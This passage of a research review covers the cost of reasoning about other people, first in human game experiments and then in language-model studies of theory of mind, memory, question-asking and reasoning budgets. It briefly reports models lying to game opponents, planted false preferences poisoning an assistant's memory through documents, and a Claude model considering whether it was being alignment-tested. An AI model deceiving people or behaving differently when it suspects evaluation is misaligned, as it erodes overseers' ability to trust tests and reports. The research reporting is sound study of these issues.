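In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) avoided this problem by multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same amount. They recruited 834 people online in 2020 and another 880 for a version revised in March 2026. Each person made one paid choice. The points they earned set their chance of winning a prize, which was $22 for some players and $2.50 for others. Anyone who didn't win got $2. The larger prize therefore made the stakes forty times as high ($20 instead of $0.50) without changing how the actions compared with one another.

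The participants played one of two games. These are a player's points in the simpler one:

| Player's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

C and D are always mistakes, because B earns more whatever the opponent does. B is also the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, so it takes one step of reasoning. An opponent who avoids mistakes will play A or B, and A is the best reply to either, so A takes two steps. In the harder game, which has slightly different payoffs, only D is always a mistake, and C takes one step, B takes two and A takes three.

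In the simpler game, the $22 prize raised the share of people choosing A by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share choosing C or D by 13. In the harder game, it reduced the share choosing D by 5 points and moved people toward B, but the share choosing A stayed around 15 percent.

In many models of strategic thinking, each player reasons to a fixed depth, so multiplying the payoffs should change nothing. These results count against those models. Alaoui and Penta's model can explain both games if a third step of reasoning takes more effort than the larger prize justified.

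But people may also have taken the third step and still chosen B. Against the actual choices of players with the $22 prize in the harder game, B earned 45.6 points on average and A earned 43.5. Someone who had worked out all three steps and rightly expected most others to stop sooner should therefore have chosen B. So the low share choosing A doesn't show that people couldn't reason that far or found it too much effort.

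Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also asked participants how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. People playing for $22 chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs more often, by 21 percentage points in the simpler game and 16 in the harder one. Higher stakes therefore led people to make better use of what they already believed, and also made their beliefs somewhat more accurate.

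People responded much less to their opponents' stakes. In the simpler game, players chose A 32 percent of the time when everyone was playing for $2.50 and 57 percent when everyone was playing for $22. Yet participants who knew that their opponent was playing for the larger prize thought the opponent was only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose A, although they had just as much reason to predict correctly.

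### Timing people's thoughts

Inferring effort from choices can be circular. If a researcher assumes that saying 17 takes three steps of reasoning, every 17 counts as evidence of three steps, even from someone who just likes the number. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier therefore recorded how long 128 students in Cologne took to decide in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* (2020).

In one game, groups of 32 students each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average won. Random choices average 50, so one step of reasoning leads to 33, two steps to 22 and three to 15. Choices that showed no steps took about 18 seconds, and each additional step went with about 5 more seconds of thought. This pattern was clear only among students who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers. Some of the others may have reached a low number by guessing.

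The students also played several versions of the undercutting game, with a bonus of 20 or 40 points. In the standard version, the larger bonus raised the average depth of play from 1.51 to 1.71 steps. In a flat version, where every choice except the top one guaranteed the same amount, the average rose from 1.46 to 1.58. These results agree with Alaoui and Penta's.

With the larger bonus, students decided about 2.4 seconds faster in the standard version, when a typical decision took 10 seconds, but 1.9 seconds slower in the flat version. If each step took a fixed time, more steps should always take longer. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier explain the results by a well-known finding that people choose faster when one option is much better than another. A larger bonus could then lead to more steps but make each one quicker, so the total time could rise or fall. The evidence for quicker steps is weak.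 The larger bonus reduced the extra time per step by about a second in the standard version, which was only marginally significant, and made almost no difference in the flat version.

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found that higher stakes increased decision times by 40 to 45 percent in both of their games. In their reanalysis of the Cologne data, the larger bonus usually lengthened decisions, though it shortened them in two of eight versions. The two analyses may differ because Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier adjusted for the order of the games, and the students sped up by about a second with each game.

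Both teams found that slower decisions tended to show deeper reasoning, but neither tested the effect of making people think for longer. More interested players might both take more time and choose better, even if the extra time didn't help them.

Another version of the undercutting game shows that people's choices can greatly overstate how many steps they reasoned. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier rearranged the guaranteed amounts so that the choice requiring nine steps offered the second-highest amount. Between 25 and 33 percent of students then made a choice that would take eight or nine steps, which almost nobody had done in the standard version. These choices took no longer than those requiring only a few steps, and a larger bonus didn't make them significantly more common. The students had probably just noticed an option that guaranteed nearly the maximum and still had a chance of the bonus.

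### Seeing what a partner sees

In conversation, people can share the effort of understanding each other. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) studied a task in which a speaker tells a listener which object on a grid to pick. The listener can see some cells that are hidden from the speaker, so the speaker can't be referring to any objects in them. Suppose both can see a cassette tape, but only the listener can see a roll of sticky tape. If the speaker says "the tape," a listener who considers the speaker's view will pick the cassette.

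In their model, each person gives the partner's view a weight *w* between 0, which means ignoring it, and 1, which means relying on it fully. The best weight maximizes

the expected chance that the listener picks the right object − β × w,

where β is the cost of taking the other's view. If β is zero, both should use a weight of 1. In one simulation with β = 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The best weight also depends on what the partner is likely to do. A listener who expects precise descriptions can pay less attention to what the speaker sees, and a speaker who expects a careless listener should say more.

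The first experiment, with 83 pairs of people, tested whether speakers allow for objects they can't see. Even when "star" was enough to identify the object among those they could see, speakers typed 1.25 more words on average if curtains hid part of the grid from them, usually adding the object's texture or color. Listeners picked the wrong object in only 2.5 percent of trials. The weight that best fitted the speakers' behavior was close to 1, so this experiment gave no sign that people only partly allowed for hidden objects to save effort. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter.

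The second experiment, with 116 pairs, used harder material from a 2003 study by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, in which listeners often picked objects that the speaker couldn't see. In that study, the researchers' accomplices played the speakers and read ambiguous instructions from a script. Hawkins and colleagues gave some speakers the same script and let others use their own words. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51 percent of the critical trials when speakers used the script and in 20 percent when speakers used their own words. Speakers who chose their own words gave more specific descriptions, such as "the clear audio cassette tape," even though they didn't know what was hidden.

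This fits the idea that listeners save effort by relying on speakers to be clear, and make mistakes when a speaker isn't. But vague instructions would also cause more errors if listeners always made the same effort. A better test is whether listeners work harder once they discover that a partner is unhelpful. Errors fell from 43 percent on the first critical trial to 30 percent on the fourth. But these figures are averages across both groups, and the model also predicts that the gap between the groups will shrink. The listeners were also corrected after every error, so they may simply have got better at the task.

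### Calculation or habit

None of these experiments measured how much effort a step of reasoning takes. Alaoui and Penta infer it from where players stop, and Hawkins and colleagues leave open whether their β stands for attention, memory or something else. A player who stops after two steps may have found the third too much effort, not thought of it, or seen no use for it. The experiments therefore don't rule out the complaint that theorists can fit any behavior by choosing how much effort to assume.

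Alaoui and Penta limit that freedom by predicting only how behavior should change when the payoffs change and the reasoning stays the same. They also tested a more specific version on published results from other games. From one game they estimated that 32 percent of players were weaker reasoners, and they used that estimate to predict behavior in four others. In a game where two players do best by coordinating on the same action, they predicted that 83 percent of players in each role would choose the more profitable action, and 96 percent did in one role and 84 percent in the other. This is better evidence than fitting each game separately, although the results were already known when Alaoui and Penta chose the model's other assumptions.

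The games are also small and unfamiliar. Someone playing the undercutting game once has to reason it out, without the experience people gain from dealing with the same colleague every day. Practice might make some steps of reasoning almost effortless, so people may stop at a different depth in a new game than they would with someone they know well. The stakes were modest, too. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves warn that very large rewards, such as a month's salary, have made people perform worse in some individual tasks.

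People whose effort responds sensibly to the stakes may not be calculating anything. Alaoui and Penta say only that players act as if they compared costs and benefits. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people learn from dealing with many partners roughly how much attention a partner needs, then make small adjustments for each new one. Such a habit can work well on average but fail with an unusual partner. The listeners with scripted speakers may have relied on such a habit, since most people they talk to try to be clear.

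These experiments provide little evidence about how much effort people put into learning one another's values. In the undercutting game, everyone knows that the opponent wants tokens, and in the grid task, both partners want the listener to pick the right object. Participants only have to work out what the other person is thinking or can see.

### From people to programs

The difference between depth of reasoning and depth of play should also apply to artificial agents. A program that treats people as simple may have a crude model of them, or a detailed one that it has no reason to use. Watching it when little is at stake wouldn't show how well it could predict people if the stakes were higher.

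The depths at which people stop reasoning in these games don't apply to computer programs. Many people take only one to three steps, perhaps because further steps are tiring or hard to keep in mind, but a short program can follow the undercutting argument down to 11 almost instantly. A program that chose 11 would do badly against people. In Alaoui and Penta's experiment, 11 earned less than any other number in nearly every condition, and the best choice was usually 17 or 18. To find that choice, the program would need to know how far people reason, which it could learn from data but not from the rules of the game.

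Researchers can also test the trade-off more directly on a program than on a person, because they can set a known penalty for each step and compare where the program stops with where it should have stopped.

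## Tests of language models that reason about users and other agents

A language model learns about people in general from its training data, and the computation this takes is spread over every later use. But even a model trained on millions of complaints has to read what a particular customer wrote, and perhaps reason about it, to work out why that customer is angry, and this takes more computation with every message. The limit on modeling people therefore depends mostly on how much inference is worth spending on each person.

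### The price of thinking about one person

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers charge by the token. Suppose a company's assistant can write 2,000 tokens of reasoning about what a customer really wants before it answers. At 10 dollars per million tokens, the reasoning costs 2 cents. If a better answer is worth 50 cents to the company, the reasoning pays for itself only if it improves more than one answer in 25. At a fifth of the price, it would pay for itself if it improved more than one in 125.

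Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that costs fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9 to 900 a year, but it didn't account for models that reason at length.

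*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models shows no clear trend, because models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. An agent can therefore expect to pay much less this year if it only needs to understand its customers as well as last year's models could, but it may not save anything if it bargains with people advised by the newest models.

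Capacity is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage soon, especially for work that requires the model to read very long texts. It also expects the shortage to raise the price of the most capable models. A file of everything someone has written to an assistant is very long, so detailed knowledge of individuals could be among the first things to become more expensive.

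### Keeping track of who knows what

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, devised a game in which tracking other players' beliefs helps a player score. The model has a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. In one scenario, B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model learns that B will have to say what is in the bag, and that a right answer will earn their team a point. It can give up half a point to tell another player what a container holds or to ask about one, or it can pass and lose nothing. It should tell B about the ball, since B would otherwise say "apple." If D had left the bag alone, telling B would waste half a point.

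Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The models first had to choose without writing any reasoning. Those released before GPT-5 (2025) did no better than chance. The most recent models matched the human participants at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognizing when it lacked information itself, for example after it had left the room while others stayed.

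Written reasoning helped a great deal, and with it the best models were nearly perfect at everything, including noticing what they didn't know. Reasoning helped most when the right move was to keep quiet. Models that answered immediately tended to tell the other player what was in the container, even when that player was an opponent or a teammate who already knew.

Ackerman then made the scenarios harder. Extra events that affected no one's beliefs made little difference to models that answered at once, but their accuracy fell when there were more changes in what someone believed, as when an object moves away and back again while B is outside. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs, with limited capacity, since a model that only matched the story to familiar ones should have done just as badly with the irrelevant events. Models that wrote out their reasoning also did worse with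 more changes in belief, but irrelevant events lowered their accuracy too. The longer description seems to have given them more chances to make a mistake in their reasoning.

In another version, the models that answered immediately received a list of what each player knew or believed, rather than the story. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| What the model had to judge | With the story | With the list |
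|---|---|---|
| Whether it was itself ignorant | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Whether its teammate knew the answer | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether its teammate's belief was true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether the other player was a teammate or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |

The models could also answer direct questions about the original stories. They identified the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7 percent of the time, although they often failed to act on it. They had the information they needed, but using it took further computation. Writing out the reasoning is one way to do that computation, which must be repeated for each new situation.

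The human participants came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman suspects that they paid more attention than most people would. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, which their developers have since replaced, so newer models may not fail in the same way. Models that wrote out their reasoning were also more likely to lie to their opponents and better at telling when a lie was worth half a point, so modeling someone's beliefs can help a system deceive them as well as help them.

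### Keeping notes on other people

Ackerman's models started each scenario afresh. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) studied repeated play against the same opponents. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of a Claude model played 100 hands of poker against one another. In half of the sessions, the players could keep notes and read them in later hands. Players also had advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

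Players with notes usually labeled their opponents, for example as aggressive, within the first seven hands. By about the fifteenth hand they were predicting what an opponent would do in a particular situation, and many later wrote about what the opponent thought of them. Players without notes showed no sign of an opponent model in any session. The advice had little effect on how sophisticated the notes became, but it made the bluffing more precise.

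Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of modeling. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker than it looks, because two language models rated the players' sophistication from their notes, and a player without notes had little opportunity to show any. The players' behavior gives some independent support. Among players given strategy advice, those with notes followed a standard style of play in 67 percent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 percent for those without. This fits the idea that the notes led players to adapt to their opponents.

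It is doubtful whether the notes were worth writing. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions against an opponent's actual play, and 55.4 percent were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who differed more. The gap between the richest and poorest player was twice as large with notes and advice as with advice alone, but this could easily have been chance. Even a real difference wouldn't have shown a benefit, because everyone at a table had the same aids, so whatever one player gained another lost. A fair test would seat players with notes against players without them.

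Keeping notes on users has a clearer benefit. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built an assistant that keeps a record of a user's preferences, and tested it mainly on simulated users whose preferences changed over time. A judge that knew the true preferences favored its answers over those of an assistant with no record 71.5 percent of the time. The figure was 58.7 percent when the assistant read the user's whole history instead, so a selective record worked better than a complete one. About seven in ten of the events the assistant observed contained no information about preferences.

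The record of a user's preferences adds roughly 630 milliseconds to each turn. The slowest part is a check in which the assistant composes its answer again without a remembered fact, to see whether that fact made a difference. Attackers can also try to plant false preferences in the record, so an agent that remembers people has to spend part of its effort deciding which memories to trust. Such attempts, for example through a document the user had asked the assistant to read, affected 11.5 percent of the assistant's responses in the attacked cases, and 24.7 percent when the attacker could study the system and adapt.

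### Whether thinking about a partner pays

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained small models to write down, before each reply, what both people in a conversation believe, want and feel. In one example, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The model writes two accounts of the friends' thoughts and feelings, and two possible replies for each account. It then simulates up to four more turns after each reply, and another model scores how far both friends achieve their goals. The researchers kept the accounts and replies that led to the highest average scores and trained the model to produce more like them.

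The models were tested on conversations between two agents with their own goals. The table gives the average goal score, out of 10, on the 14 hardest scenarios.

| Model | No training | No training, but writes down mental states | Trained on replies only | Trained on mental states and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.88 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.70 | 6.32 |
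| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 5.68 |

Writing down mental states helped all three models even without training, and training on both mental states and replies helped more. But the benefit depended on the scenario. For the larger Qwen model without training, writing down mental states added 0.60 on the hard scenarios and only 0.04 across the full set of 90. An agent that reasoned about its partner's mind in every conversation would therefore often use extra computation for little benefit.

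These scores average the success of both speakers, and the training favored replies that served both. For an agent that cares only about its own goals, the relevant score is its own. When the trained 3-billion-parameter model talked with an untrained 7-billion-parameter partner, it scored 3.95 for itself, while the untrained version that wrote down mental states scored 4.35. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did better for itself with three of four partners and tied with the fourth. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a small model may have difficulty achieving its goals when it talks with a larger one. The scores also measure the benefit of the modeling without subtracting anything for the extra text that the model writes before every reply.

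### When a question is worth asking

An agent can often save inference by asking people what they want, but answering takes their time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this trade-off into a rule that a language model can follow without further training.

Suppose an assistant has to book one of two flights. From what the user has said, it estimates a 60 percent chance that they want the cheaper flight and a 40 percent chance that they want the direct one. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so booking the cheaper flight now has an expected value of 0.6. The assistant could first ask whether the user would pay more to avoid a stop. To estimate the value of asking, it simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis. Suppose it predicts a 90 percent chance of a yes if they want the direct flight and a 90 percent chance of a no if they want the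 cheaper one. A booking that follows the answer would then be right 90 percent of the time, so the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

If each question costs 0.1, the net value of asking is 0.2, so the assistant asks. If the user says no, the assistant becomes 93 percent sure that they want the cheaper flight. No further question can add more than 0.07, which is less than its cost, so the assistant books the flight. In the full method, the model generates several questions, estimates the value of each this way, and asks the best one if its value exceeds its cost. This is Russell and Wefald's myopic rule, applied to questions instead of computations.

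The value-of-information rule takes the stakes into account, which a rule that waits for a fixed level of confidence can't do. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an animal-guessing game, in which a right answer is worth 1, and a medical diagnosis, in which it is worth 10. Each question subtracts 0.05 from the score in both. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at 55 percent confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent that waited for 90 percent confidence asked 17 questions and gave the same answer. In the medical case, the agent with the 90 percent threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis. Another question was still worth 0.70 at that point, so the value-of-information agent kept going and changed its diagnosis.

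The researchers compared the rule with several alternatives, including asking a fixed number of questions and waiting for a chosen level of confidence, each with its best settings. They report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table shows the results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the animal and medical tasks combined.

| Cost of each question | Best alternative | Value-of-information rule |
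|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the rule did worse than asking nothing. The rule asks a question only when the model's estimates predict a net gain, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals and less accurate for illnesses.

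The advantage may also be smaller than the table suggests. For the same model and tasks at a cost of 0.05, the paper's appendix gives 4.05 for the rule and 3.79 for the best alternative. Some of the matches were also narrow losses. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, which is low enough for an agent to ask every question with little penalty, the rule scored 14.14, while an agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the illness scored 14.40.

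### The cost that the rule leaves out

Dong and colleagues account for the user's time but not for the computation used to simulate the user's answers. This computation is considerable. To choose each question in the animal game, the model generates five yes-or-no candidates and predicts the answer to each for every animal on a list of 100. It then re-estimates its probabilities for both possible answers to each candidate, which makes ten new estimates for every question it asks.

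Suppose each of these estimates lowered the score by 0.001, a tenth of the smallest deduction for a question. Ten of them would lower it by 0.01, which would double that deduction. The reported scores equal the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the rule's 14.14 would fall to about 12.9. The agent that asks a fixed number of questions doesn't simulate any answers, so its score would stay at 14.40.

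The real ratio could be much lower, since a person's attention is valuable and computation is getting cheaper. But the results can't show whether the simulation is worth running until someone sets that ratio. An agent that weighed computation against the person's attention would also face the regress of metareasoning, so a simple rule, such as asking two questions about any purchase over 100 dollars, might work nearly as well.

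Hossain and colleagues derive a simpler condition for when an agent should ask the user a question. They express the cost of a question as a fraction of the harm from one mistake. Asking is worthwhile if that cost plus the chance of a misleading answer is less than the agent's chance of a mistake without asking. If the agent would be wrong 20 percent of the time and the user's answer would mislead it 5 percent of the time, the question is worth asking if it costs less than 15 percent of the harm from one mistake. The agent can check this without simulating anything, but it needs a good estimate of how often it is wrong.

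### Users who differ from the majority

Even an assistant that wants the best for its users may do well to ask them nothing. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show this with a simple model. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. There are two types of user, with opposite preferences, but each preference of a given user departs from the type with probability *p*. The assistant asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets *B* of its guesses wrong, the user's utility is

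n − k − B.

A question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose someone is planning a trip, with ten preferences and *p* = 0.1, and the two types of traveler are equally common. An assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences wrong, for a utility of 5. After one question it can guess each of the other nine correctly 82 percent of the time, which raises the utility to 7.38. The assistant should stop there, because a second question lowers the utility to 6.56. It has already learned most of what it can about the traveler's type from the first answer.

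If nine travelers in ten belong to the same type, an assistant that asks nothing and plans for the majority gets 8.2 preferences right on average. Asking a question would lower the utility to 7.38. Even a question that always revealed the traveler's type would only bring it to 8.1, so the assistant should ask nothing. However, travelers in the majority then get nine of their ten preferences, while those in the minority get one.

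The assistant counts everyone's utility equally, but it ignores the minority because they are rare and every question burdens all users. The tutor who assumes that every student dislikes humiliation misses the exceptional student for the same reason. A designer can change this by giving more weight to the worst-off users, which often makes more questions worthwhile. In the two-type model, however, raising that weight far enough brings the best number of questions back to zero, because each question also burdens the worst-off user.

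Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as the ones they liked and applying a penalty of 0.3 for each question. The average user did best with four questions. When the researchers gave much more weight to the users who did worst, the best number rose to nine and then ten. For the average user, the first two questions didn't help enough to offset their penalty, and a gain appeared only at the third. Information about taste in sushi therefore had increasing returns at first, as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. An assistant that estimates the value of one question at a time, as Dong and colleagues' does, would probably not have asked the first question.

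### What models judge worth knowing

All these methods assume that the agent knows which decision the information is for, but an interviewer often doesn't. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that asking job candidates whether they would relocate removes as much uncertainty as asking whether they prefer coffee to tea, though only the first answer matters much to a recruiter. They asked 11 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, whether an argument was worth pursuing for someone investigating a given topic. Each model judged 142 arguments against 71 topics, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to answering yes.

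The models agreed about obvious cases but disagreed widely about others. One argument considered for an investigation into whether "we should oppose collectivism" was that having many political parties makes it harder to reach a majority. Three models gave at least a 97 percent probability that this argument was worth pursuing, and three others gave a probability near zero. Correlations between pairs of models' judgments were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

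These differences add up over a conversation. In simulated interviews of 100 steps, one model explored about 23 topics and another about 45, although both had the same instructions and always pursued the point they rated highest. A developer who chooses a model for its price may therefore also be unknowingly choosing what the assistant learns about its users.

The models were also poor at recognizing what they had already learned. By Good's theorem, a fact that repeats what the agent knows has no value. But when a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was given a point that closely resembled one the person had already confirmed, it rated the point 0.89, compared with 0.90 without the earlier conversation. When the instructions said that repetition was less valuable, the rating fell from 0.82 to 0.26. A version with 7 billion parameters did not follow even that instruction. The ratings are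 therefore a poor substitute for calculating the value of information, at least in models of this size, which are much smaller than the best commercial ones.

### Training models to ration their reasoning

A developer can also build the trade-off into the model during training. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt based directly on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. They rewarded a model's written reasoning by

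ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − γ × the number of tokens,

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model writes 100 tokens. If this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 1.39 and the reward is 0.39. If the probability rises only from 0.7 to 0.9, the gain is 0.25 and the reward is −0.75, so the model should have answered at once.

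The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model, for five rounds in all. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 63.5 percent accuracy using 146 tokens per question, compared with 61.9 percent and 215 tokens for a standard method that rewards only correct answers. The model also learned to write less on easy problems. Like the search for a bounded-optimal program, the training weighs costs and benefits in advance, so the model needn't calculate the value of each thought as it runs.

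Developers have since greatly reduced the number of tokens their models use to reason. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic substantially shortened its models' reasoning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and the drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million on the mathematics problems shows how large such reductions can be. This doesn't show that developers used a reward like De Sabbata and colleagues', because newer models can also do more within each step, which leaves less to write down. Many models also still have a setting for reasoning effort, so a person partly decides when they stop.

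Nobody has shown that a model trained this way would reason the right amount about people. De Sabbata and colleagues found that written reasoning helped mainly with arithmetic and logic and added little elsewhere. A model trained on such questions might learn that questions about people rarely need much reasoning. Ackerman's results suggest this would be a mistake whenever the answer depends on who believes what.

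The reward also determines which facts about people are useful for a model to reason about, and human raters can reward only what they notice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a version of a new Claude model usually considered whether it was in a test of its alignment. This shows that a trained model can use inference to reason about the people judging it, but not that training rewarded it for doing so. The habit might come from the many discussions of AI testing in its training data, and recognizing a test requires much less than modeling what the testers value. Training the same model with and without a penalty for tokens would help show whether the reward encouraged the habit, because reasoning that never raised the reward should become rarer under the penalty.
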